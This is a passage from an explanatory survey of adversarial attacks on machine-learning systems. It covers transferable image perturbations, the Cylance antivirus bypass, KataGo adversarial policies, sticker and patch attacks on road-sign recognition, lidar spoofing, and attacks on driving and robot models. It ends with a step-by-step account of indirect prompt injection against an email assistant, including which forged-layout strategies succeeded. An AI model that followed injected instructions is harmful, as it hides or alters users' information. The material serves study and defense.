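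This also suggests why attacks transfer between models. If two companies train separate models on similar photographs, the models will tend to learn the same faint patterns, so an attack that reverses a pattern can fool both. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the "mislabelled" pictures were also fooled most often by attacks designed using the original model.

These patterns may have some meaning to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes tests in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did well above chance for most of the images.

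### Some adversarial examples are just flaws

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks designed to avoid the shared features. The method searches for a slight change to an image that makes one network misclassify it while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still classify it correctly. These changes worked on the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new model classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly.

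A network can also have weak spots that don't correspond to anything in the data. Nakkiran produced some by training a network to tell black squares from white ones. The best possible rule for that task could tolerate a change of 0.9 in every pixel. But some of the training labels were wrong, and fitting them made the network so sensitive that a change of 0.01 could reverse almost every answer.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs won't be enough as long as models also rely on fragile features. This position is more modest than the original paper's title suggests, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict it.

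In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) raised a different problem, that the slight alterations might have carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features and the new model might have learned from those. In the version with random labels, Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to such traces. This objection does not apply to the harder version, where the robust features point to the wrong label. Its 43.7% accuracy is therefore better evidence than the random-label version's higher 63.3%.

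*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to distinguish attacks that exploit features of the data from attacks that exploit flaws in one particular model. The researchers train four more copies of the attacked model from different random starts and compare the copies' average answer for the original image and the altered one. If the alteration changes their answer about as much as swapping in a real picture of the other class would, it has changed a feature of the data. If their answer barely changes, the attack exploits a flaw in the attacked model. The smallest alterations often exploited flaws, and beyond a certain size most attacks exploited features.

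Attacks that relied on a model's flaws were also easier to undo. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images, about 95% of those from a standard attack kept their wrong label, but about 86% of those built not to transfer to other models returned to the correct one.

Features that many models share are much more valuable to an outside attacker than flaws specific to one network. If every model learns a feature from the same sort of data, an attacker can study it without access to the target network. A flaw in one network is of little use to someone who can't inspect or query that network, and it may stop working when the camera turns slightly.

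### The malware detector and the video game

In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed that one learned bias could let attackers get past a commercial antivirus program. The program, sold by the BlackBerry-owned company Cylance, used a neural network in place of a list of known viruses. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers who said they weren't AI experts got past it.

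They had a copy of the product, which anyone could buy. They learned from its detailed log that it scored every program from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). They took the software apart until they could run the scoring part on its own, and found that it converted each program into 7,000 features before calculating the score. Changing thousands of features by hand would have been impractical, but many depended only on whether certain pieces of text appeared somewhere in the file, and text is easy to add.

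The researchers still needed to know which text made a file look harmless. The product had a second mechanism that could overrule the network for a few dozen families of programs, presumably because the network had been getting them wrong. One of these families was a popular online game. The researchers bought the game, extracted the text from its main program and added it to the end of a hacking tool, which raised the tool's score from −852 to +999.

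The hacking tool still worked, so "malicious" was still the correct label. The game's text changed the network's own score, so the overruling mechanism wasn't responsible for the result. Skylight Cyber had considered disguising malware as one of the exempted programs but dropped the idea because too many features would have to match. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the network to accept the game, and that this training had made the network associate the game's text too strongly with harmless programs. SC Media reported that the exemption caused the bias, but nobody outside Cylance could check how it had trained the model.

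The same text worked on the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019. In a test of 384 malicious files, adding it several times got 88.54% of them classified as harmless. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning, gives a success rate of about 85% and adds that Cylance's own tests put it at 50%. Cylance also disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal". Even at 50%, an attacker could expect to get half of their malicious programs through with almost no effort.

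The whole project, including the write-up, took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Skylight published without warning Cylance first, and Loeb (2019) criticised Skylight for this in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. The researchers explained that they didn't consider the bypass a software vulnerability. In a narrow sense they were right, since the network was calculating its scores as designed, but customers were still exposed.

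Cylance released a fix within three days. The fix added checks for tampering, made the model detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it couldn't verify the fix to the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published text from working and to make similar tricks harder to find. It expected the underlying problem to be hard to solve, because an attacker could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features enough to evade detection.

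### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which players place stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength.

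The attacking program beat KataGo without playing well. Its most successful strategy is to let KataGo build a large, ring-shaped group of stones and then surround it. KataGo doesn't defend the group until it is too late. The strategy also beat other superhuman Go programs that the attacking program had never played, and it was simple enough for human experts to learn and use without a computer.

Training KataGo against the attack only partly fixed the problem. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that after KataGo's developer added examples of such positions to its training, a newly trained attacker that also used rings won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and from another in which KataGo gives its opponent two stones. A further attacker, which used bigger and more oblong rings, won 56% of its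 games against the May 2024 version.

KataGo was searching through 65,536 steps per move in that last result, so extra search didn't remove the weakness. The attackers' win rate fell well below the original 97%, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that the extra training makes attacks harder and may narrow their range. But each repair worked better against the known rings than against later ones.

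It isn't clear that this blind spot is a learned bias as defined here, but it could be. Large connected groups were presumably almost always safe in KataGo's games against itself, so KataGo may have learned to treat size and connection as signs of safety. The attacker would then be exploiting that bias.

There are two problems with that account. In the Cylance case, the attackers changed a feature, but the malware was still malware. In Go, the attacker changes the correct answer, because the ring goes from safe to doomed while KataGo still evaluates it as safe. The definition could be stretched to cover this, because in both cases the attacker breaks the link between a feature and the answer. The more serious problem is that a high win rate doesn't identify any feature. The attack might instead exploit a gap in the training data, with too few examples of surrounded rings for KataGo to learn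 how to handle them.

The evidence fits a gap in the training data at least as well as a learned bias. Programs that learn from strong play would all lack the same strange positions, which would explain why the attack transfers between them. Adding the missing positions to training helped, as one would expect with a gap, but new ring shapes still caused trouble. "Blind spot" is therefore the safer description until someone shows which feature KataGo relies on. Defenders would address a gap by adding more examples of the missing kind, but a bias calls for examples in which the misleading feature points to the wrong answer.

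### Models that grade text or read pictures

The definition also applies to systems built on language models. Suppose a company grades written answers with a language model that learned from the judgements of people who usually gave longer answers higher marks. That would be reasonable if longer answers tended to be better. But a candidate could then pad a wrong answer with confident, well-organised paragraphs, and the length would raise the mark even though the answer was still wrong. Writing an instruction to the grader into the answer is a different attack, because it exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions in its input.

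A *vision-language model*, which takes in pictures and text together, may learn to rely on words visible in a picture, because in many photographs they name the object they appear on. If an online marketplace used such a model to look for counterfeit handbags, and the model relied on the brand name in the picture, a seller could make the name larger and clearer to pass off a fake. As with the spam filter, an evaluator can test for a learned bias by changing the suspect feature while keeping the true answer fixed, then checking whether the output changes.

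### How an attacker finds a bias

The attackers described above did not have to break into any system, though Herpig suggests that an attacker might break into a training environment to learn a model's biases and then exploit them from the outside world.

Attackers can find a model's learned biases using only its training data or something similar. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, the spammers with no access to the filter worked out their 112 words from 1987 news articles and a public archive of spam, without seeing the Hotmail messages used to train it. They only needed text in which the same words were typical of honest writing, and such text is hard to keep from anyone.

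A copy of the product gives much more precise information. Skylight could test as many files as it liked on its own computers, where Cylance had no way to notice. Since every customer had the same model, any bias the researchers found in one copy was present in all of them.

Repeated queries work even if the model stays on the owner's server, but they take effort. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million advertisements through a spam filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. In their paper *Adversarial Learning*, an attacker needs only enough information to build an attack and doesn't have to reconstruct the whole model.

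The Go researchers automated the search for weaknesses in KataGo. Their attacking program played against it and kept whatever won, which exposed that KataGo was bad at rings without anyone having to suspect this in advance. People then studied the program's games and learned the trick.

An attacker who can't query the target can look for biases in a surrogate model. This works for features that both models have learned, but Nakkiran's results suggest that it doesn't work for flaws peculiar to one network. KataGo in effect served as a surrogate for the other Go programs that the ring strategy defeated.

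## Manipulated physical objects and signals

In the experiments on handwritten digits, the researchers directly changed the pixel values that the model received. Someone who vandalizes a road sign can't do that, and doesn't control the distances and angles from which a car's camera sees the sign. Many patterns that fool a model as image files stop working when they are printed and photographed. In 2017 it was still an open question whether this alone kept real systems safe.

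### Between the object and the model

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the obstacles to fooling a classifier by altering a stop sign. The camera's distance and angle change constantly as a car approaches. A sign 40 feet away looks an eighth as wide as one 5 feet away, so it covers about a sixty-fourth as many pixels, and fine details blur together. Light and weather change the colours, and there may be dirt on the lens. Digital attacks usually alter the background as well as the object, but an attacker altering a real sign controls only its surface. Printers can't produce every colour, and those they can produce come out slightly wrong.

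The change also has to be large enough for a camera to register. The change to each pixel that fooled GoogLeNet was about the smallest an image file can record, and printing and photographing the image would almost certainly erase it. Physical attacks are therefore usually visible, so the attacker tries to make them look innocent. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers like graffiti, which people expect on signs and ignore.

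### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with these obstacles by building them into the calculation. Instead of looking for a pattern that fools the model in one image, they looked for one that fools it on average over many random views:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda \, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

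Here $x$ is the object's original colouring and $x'$ is the altered one. Each $t$ is one view, a combination of distance, angle, lighting and so on, and $T$ is the range of views the attacker wants to cover. The model receives the image $t(x')$, and $P$ is the probability it gives to $y^{*}$, the wrong label the attacker wants. The term $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping that difference small.

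The method, which they call *expectation over transformation*, works as follows:

1. The attacker sets the range of conditions. For printed objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation, brightness from half to double, and random errors in each colour to stand for the printer's mistakes.
2. A graphics program draws the object as it would look in a batch of random views, 40 at a time.
3. The computer averages the quantity in the brackets over the batch and works out, for each point on the surface, which change of colour would raise the average.
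4. It changes the colours slightly in that direction, draws some new views and repeats.

The third step is possible because, for a fixed view, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of the colors of points on the surface, plus a constant. The computer can therefore trace a pixel's effect back to the paint.

The new method averages the logarithm of the wrong label's probability across views, which heavily penalises any view in which the attack almost fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead, 0.05 from the left and 0.10 from the right, while pattern B gives it 0.5 from all three. An attack designed for the front view would use A, but the new method selects B because B's average logarithm is higher (−0.69, compared with −1.77 for A).

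Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, altered so that a classifier would label them as a rifle and an espresso, which were labels chosen at random. They photographed each object 100 times from different positions. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and recognised it as a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and recognised it as a baseball in 10. Before the alterations, the classifier had recognised both objects every time.

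These were white-box attacks, so they don't show what somebody could do without access to the model. Covering a wider range of views generally requires a bigger visible change, and the method isn't guaranteed to work outside the chosen range. But it showed that ordinary variation in views can't be relied on to protect cameras by itself. The method also works as an adaptive attack on defences that randomly shift or distort each image, because the attacker can add those distortions to the range.

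### Glasses, road signs and patches

A year earlier, *Accessorize to a crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) had shown that printed eyeglass frames could fool face recognition, letting the wearer avoid recognition or pass as another person. The paper mostly assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the recognition model. Its follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), explains that the attacker can change only the physical objects that appear in an image, and that an ordinary printer must be able to produce the frames.

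To keep the colours printable, Sharif and colleagues devised a penalty that Eykholt and colleagues later reused:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p}} \prod_{p'} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

The penalty for each colour $\hat{p}$ in the pattern is the product of its distances from all the printable colours $p'$. If the colour is printable, one of those distances is zero, so the penalty is zero.

The glasses worked under easy conditions. Athalye and colleagues point out that Sharif's team optimised them over a fixed set of portraits taken from the front, and Eykholt and colleagues add that distance and lighting hardly varied. Such conditions may be realistic for a door with face recognition, where everybody stands in the same place, but not for a road.

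Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs for that reason. They also optimised over many views, but they included photographs of real signs in different conditions, in case a simulation missed some physical effect. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made their classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 positions they tried, between 5 and 40 feet away. Stickers that looked like graffiti lettering worked from only 10 of the 15. They then fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame of the video. With the black and white stickers, the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of those frames.

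The experiments tested image classifiers, not self-driving cars, though the results became famous as a danger to self-driving cars. The researchers had trained the classifiers themselves, had full access to them, and cropped every picture by hand so that it showed little besides the sign. When they cropped less carefully, the attack's success rate against the same classifier averaged 70%.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that a classifier is the wrong target. A classifier labels a picture of a sign, but a car needs a *detector*, which has to find the sign in a street scene, draw a box around it and then label the box. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt team's pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as the ordinary ones.

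They suggested several explanations. Close cropping removes much of the effect of distance and slant before the classifier receives the image. The classifier worked with images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each of YOLO's predictions draws on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker might have to change more pixels to fool YOLO. And a detector never places its box perfectly, so the pattern keeps shifting inside it.

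Eykholt's team had designed the stickers for other models, so this was evidence that the stickers transferred poorly, not that detectors were immune. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector. Eykholt's team adapted the stickers to fool the YOLO detector before the end of 2017. The wider objection has held up better, because making a whole car misbehave is still much harder than fooling one component.

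The *adversarial patch* does away with the need to touch the target at all. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed picture that an attacker can place anywhere in a camera's view. With one such sticker on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The classifier has to choose one label for the whole photograph, so the patch only needs to be a stronger cue than everything else in it. (A detector, which labels objects one by one, might just report a toaster beside the other things on the table.)

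The glasses had to be designed for one attacker's face, whereas a patch works in scenes its designer has never seen. Brown and colleagues note that someone could share a patch online for others to print. Defences against small changes may also be useless against a patch, because it changes a small area by a large amount.

### Attacks on the sensor

When an attacker puts stickers on a sign, the camera records the altered sign accurately, but the model misclassifies it. An attack on the sensor makes the measurement itself false, so even a model that interprets its input correctly could give the wrong answer.

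Many self-driving vehicles measure distance with lidar, which sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times the reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a reflection that returns after 100 nanoseconds has travelled 30 metres and comes from something 15 metres away. Many such measurements make up a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker who fires laser pulses back at the lidar at the right moments can add points where there is nothing, and the car may brake for an obstacle that doesn't exist. The timing has to be precise, since an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres.

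*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, distinguishes this kind of falsification (*spoofing*) from *jamming*, which drowns out the real signal. Attackers can also spoof radar and satellite navigation. Successful spoofing produces readings that look normal, whereas a jammed sensor may show that something is wrong.

An attacker can also alter what a camera records without touching the object in front of it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with faint dots that goes on the camera lens. On a car's camera, one sticker could affect the classification of every stop sign on a journey. But the attacker has to reach the car, which is in the deployment environment and which the owner can secure, for example by locking it in a garage.

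### When a vehicle combines sensors

Self-driving vehicles often combine cameras, lidar and radar, partly so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. Cameras perform badly in the dark, for instance, while radar works in fog but gives a coarse picture. An attacker might therefore have to deceive several sensors at once. But *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies, argues that the software that combines the sensors' data is also a target.

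In *early fusion*, the software merges raw or lightly processed sensor data before detecting objects. In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches up their detections. Under one common rule, the software projects the lidar's box onto the camera image and accepts a match if the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, is large enough.

This rule has a weakness, because a flat image contains little information about distance. Suppose there is a real car 40 metres ahead, and an attacker uses false laser returns to create a second car of the same size in front of it, 32 metres away. In the image, the false car's box is 40/32, or 1.25, times as wide and as high as the real one. If both boxes have the same centre, the overlap is 1/1.25², or 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the software accepts the false lidar car as a match for the car in the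 camera image, and the camera has in effect confirmed an obstacle 8 metres too close. Khan and colleagues cite "frustum attacks" that stay consistent with both sensors in this way. (A frustum is the wedge of space that lies behind one box in an image.)

These numbers are invented, and a real system may have other checks. Khan and colleagues found that most published attacks target a single sensor and that real-world tests are scarce. They have only simulated their own attack, which combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar returns. There is good reason to doubt that adding sensors automatically makes a system more secure, but much less evidence about how often such attacks would succeed against a vehicle on the road.

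### Tests on four production cars

Extra sensors help less with road signs, because a sticker changes neither the shape nor the distance that a lidar measures. Ordinary cars also read signs, and researchers can rent them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, the paper lists five car models (a Tesla, a Toyota, a Nissan, a Mazda and a Hyundai) without revealing which four of them were tested.

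The researchers concentrated on *hiding*, altering a real sign so that the car doesn't detect it. They chose three published attacks that had already worked on physical signs and transferred between research models: a 2018 adaptation of Eykholt's stickers to object detectors, *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Nobody had released the code, so they rebuilt all three. Because the cars' models are secret, they designed each attack on two surrogate models, a version of YOLO and one of Faster R-CNN.

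One of the cars recognizes only stop signs, two recognize only speed limit signs, and one recognizes both, so there were five functions to attack. Combining these with three attacks and two surrogate models gave 30 combinations. The researchers tried each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

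The attack worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and never worked for the other 28. That is an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between models. The attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had the best previous record, with a success rate of 89.8% in its own paper and a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

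Both successful attacks fooled the same function, stop-sign recognition in the car that also reads speed limits. The 2018 stickers succeeded when the researchers designed them using Faster R-CNN, and the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* succeeded when they used YOLO. Neither attack required access to the car's software. The low average success rate across the four cars understates the risk to owners of that model. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer.

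With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 60% of the time would fail every run in about 6% of cases, so one or two of the 28 combinations might be more effective than they look. But if all 28 worked 10% of the time and the runs were independent, the chance of all 84 runs failing would be about 1 in 7,000. Attacks that transfer well between research models clearly don't transfer well to production cars in general.

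Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems generous, because the figure includes every car from all five brands, although they tested one model from each of four.

### Why cars that remember signs are harder to fool

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. In every trial, the three cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

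This design is sensible even without attackers, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry briefly blocks the view of it. Because the car stores a sign after a single detection, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent detection throughout the approach, while one who wants the car to register a false sign has to succeed only once.

Suppose there are $n$ moments at which the car could detect a sign, and that they are independent. If hiding works with probability $p$ at each moment and faking works with probability $q$, the overall chances are

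$$P(\text{hide}) = p^{\,n}, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1 - q)^{n}$$

Over 20 moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack with a 10% chance of faking a sign at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The first attack fools nine times as many frames as the second, which is how attacks are usually measured, but it is about one-seventh as likely to succeed against a car with this kind of memory.

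Independence is a simplification, because two frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, and a sticker that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next. If the result were the same in all 20 moments, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and faking 10%, the same rates as in the frame counts. Real attacks presumably fall between these extremes.

The number of moments is also uncertain. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 2.2 seconds. Wang and colleagues found that a one-second view was enough for a car to store a sign, but they couldn't determine the minimum. If a car needs a full second, there are only about two moments, and the 90% attack hides the sign 79% of the time. If a car needs only a single frame and records 20 frames a second, there are about 45 moments, and the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time.

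Wang and colleagues rescored the three hiding attacks using the same reasoning. They let the success rate vary with distance and averaged over several speeds and storage times. They printed the altered stop signs and filmed them outdoors, but tested research models instead of cars. The black-box figures are averages over six models.

| Attack | White-box, share of frames | White-box, with memory | Black-box, share of frames | Black-box, with memory |
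|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers for detectors (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The sticker results show how weakness over one range of distances can ruin an attack. In the white-box test, the stickers fooled the model in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory would have stored the sign. Surprisingly, they did better in the black-box test, probably because the average includes a few models that they fooled at almost every distance.

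The same calculation makes false signs look much more dangerous. The version of the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack that fakes a stop sign scores 87.6% with memory in the white-box test and 64.2% in the black-box test. But Wang and colleagues didn't try false signs on the four cars, so this prediction is untested.

Memory can't be the whole explanation for the low success rate on real cars. No attack fooled the one car without it, which poor transfer from the surrogate models to the car's own model would explain. Two attacks did fool one car with memory, which a per-frame success rate close to 100% would explain. The slow speed of the tests may also have lowered the success rate. A car at 5 mph has six times as long to detect a sign as one at 30 mph, so hiding a sign from a car with memory could be easier on a road than in the car park.

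### Models that drive cars and move robots

In newer self-driving designs, a single model turns camera images into a planned path, so there is no separate sign reader to fool. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack meant to lead such a vehicle to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacker drives in front of the victim with a screen on the back of their car. Before the trip, they prepare patterns for the screen that each make the model steer by a set amount, such as 6 degrees to the left. During the trip, a rear-facing camera records how the victim's vehicle responds, and software picks the next pattern to correct any drift.

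This feedback lets the screen change its pattern when the victim doesn't turn enough, whereas a sticker's pattern is fixed and has to work in conditions that its designer only guessed at. Sun and colleagues optimised the patterns over varied scenes, as Athalye's method does. They also periodically made the background as unfavourable to the attack as possible, so that the patterns would work in the worst conditions as well as on average.

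In a driving simulator, the attack brought the victim to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving models. On one route, the victim followed the whole false route in 11 of 14 weather and light conditions. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two of the failures, and in the third the low sun reflected off the attacker's car and changed its colours. The main results don't include runs with a blank screen, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the patterns rather than from having a car in front to follow.

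Sun and colleagues' physical test was much more modest, using a toy car indoors with a phone as the screen. They programmed the toy to go straight ahead. In one room, the "left" pattern made it steer 20.5 degrees to the left on average and the "right" pattern 13.1 degrees to the right, compared with 1.4 degrees with no pattern. The patterns therefore still work when shown on a real screen and captured by a real camera, but the toy was not following a route, so the test did not show whether they could divert a car from one. None of the tests used a production car.

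Some driving models also accept written instructions, which attackers can manipulate. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) disrupted Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models in simulation by scrambling letters and words in the text the models received, without changing any object or sensor. A sign can also carry written commands.

The physical evidence is stronger for robots. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two models that move robot arms according to camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as to pick up two bottles. They placed a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres in the robot's workspace. They had no access to the models' gradients, so they changed all the pattern's colours at random, ran the task, ran it again with the opposite changes, and adjusted the colours towards whichever version did more harm. This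 took about a week of computing in a simulator.

They then printed the ball and put it in front of a real two-armed robot. Over five tasks, the average success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for one model and from 60.2% to 28.4% for the other. In simulations of 13 tasks, the ball was most damaging in cluttered scenes with changing light, where both models' success rates fell from about a third to about 2%.

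Any unfamiliar ball on the table might confuse a robot, even one without a pattern, and the published tables include no test with a plain ball. They include balls with weaker patterns, which Yang and colleagues made by dropping parts of the optimisation target. In simulation, the weakest pattern lowered the success rate by 8 to 12 percentage points, while the full pattern lowered it by 31 to 40. If a plain ball would lower it no more than the weakest pattern did, most of the drop with the full pattern is due to the pattern itself.

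## Outside text that a model treats as instructions

A model can read outside text correctly and then act on it as if the model's owner had written it. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection. The patterned ball causes a different failure, lowering a robot's success rate by making the model misjudge the scene.

### One stream of text

Suppose company D gives its staff an assistant, built on a language model, that can read, flag and send email. An employee asks it to check for urgent messages. One of the new messages is from a stranger. It looks like an advertisement, but it contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and to leave it out of the summary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe this scenario, which works as follows:

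1. Company D's software begins the model's input with standing instructions about the assistant's job and its tools.
2. The software adds the employee's request.
3. The model outputs a call to the mailbox tool. The software runs the tool and adds the results to the input, including the full text of the stranger's message.
4. The model processes all of this as one sequence and produces a likely continuation. If the stranger's instruction has enough influence, the continuation is a call to mark the deadline email as read.
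5. The software runs that call with the employee's permissions, because it looks the same as a call she wanted.
6. The model writes a summary that leaves out the deadline.

The software marks where each part of the input begins. Developers also train models to prioritize the company's instructions over the user's, and to give text from tools no authority of its own. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the rest of the input, the priority is only a tendency the model learned from examples, and no separate program controls which words can influence the choice of tool.

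In a conventional mail program, the text of a message doesn't reach the code that decides what to send. Database programmers largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. An ordinary language model has only one input for both, so company D can't separate them this way.

### Misclassification and misuse

If company D ran a spam filter on the stranger's message, the filter could at worst mislabel it. The assistant could correctly identify the message as advertising and still hide a different email, so testing how accurately the assistant sorts mail wouldn't reveal the weakness.

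A hidden instruction in a CV can lead a model to the same wrong score as a misleading hobby, but removing hobbies from the model's input wouldn't stop the instruction from working.

Indirect injection also differs from a user's own attempt to misuse a model. Dziemian and colleagues credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection. OpenAI makes a similar distinction, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In a direct attack, a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, whereas in an indirect attack the malicious instructions arrive in material that a tool supplies to the model.

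In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, so Company D knows who they are and can close their account. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker doesn't need an account.

### Obedience as a learned bias

A model's tendency to obey any instruction in its input seems to fit the definition of a learned bias. Suppose 98% of the instructions in its training examples come from a developer or user and should be followed, while the other 2% appear inside quoted documents and should not. A model that follows every instruction is right 98% of the time without learning to tell the sources apart. A stranger who emails an instruction to the user can then change the assistant's summary of the inbox, even though the correct summary stays the same.

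This account is flawed because the assistant's job is to follow instructions. Unlike a spam filter, which could ignore a few innocent words and still work, an assistant that ignored instructions would be useless. It should even follow some outside instructions, for example if the employee asks it to do whatever her manager's latest email requests. Whether it should obey depends on who wrote the text and what the user has delegated.

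The definition fits better if the feature is the appearance of authority. In training, a passage laid out like a user's message nearly always was one, but anyone can type the same layout into an email. Participants in the competition imitated the markers between parts of the input, earlier messages in the conversation, or the model's own reasoning. Of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues distinguished, imitating the model's reasoning succeeded most often, in 4.3% of attempts. The average for all attempts was 3.2%, so a forged layout alone gives an attacker little advantage.

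The explanation is different if the employee copies a stranger's email into her own request. The software then marks all of it as coming from her, and the model may have no way to tell who wrote which sentence. Training on the markers would not fix this, because the information is missing.

### A web page that asks AI systems not to copy it

Suppose a newspaper puts a line at the top of each article, visible to everyone, asking AI systems not to copy the text. An employee asks an AI assistant to paste an article into a report, and the assistant declines because of that line. Taken literally, the definition of indirect prompt injection covers this case, because the line is an instruction in outside material and the newspaper put it there so that models would obey it. Dziemian and colleagues require that the user not want the attacker's goal, but that doesn't clearly exclude the newspaper,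 because the employee wanted the copy.

Calling the newspaper's request an attack would still be odd, because the newspaper has a legitimate interest in who copies its articles, whereas the stranger has no legitimate say in which emails the employee sees. The newspaper's request can also still work if the assistant tells the employee about it and lets her decide, while the fake advertisement fails as soon as she hears about it. A reasonable narrower definition would therefore cover only instructions that depend on the user not knowing about them or on the author claiming authority they don't have.

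This test has awkward cases, such as a shop that openly displays a line asking AI systems not to compare its prices with those of other shops. If the assistant simply obeys, the employee may pay too much without learning why. Company D is safest if the assistant treats text from the newspaper, the shop and the stranger in the same way, as a fact about the page or message, and lets the user or the company decide what to do about it.

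Website owners already have a more limited way to make such requests, a file called robots.txt that indicates which pages automated programs may collect. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, the crawler that collects the company's training data follows standard practice on these files. A conventional program can read robots.txt according to fixed rules, so a hostile file can mislead the crawler about which pages to collect but can't make it do something unrelated, such as forward somebody's email.

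### Printed signs as commands

A self-driving car has to obey road signs, so it can't treat all outside instructions as mere information. It also has no easy way to check who put a sign up. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an attacker adds written commands to the surroundings of a vehicle controlled by a vision-language model.

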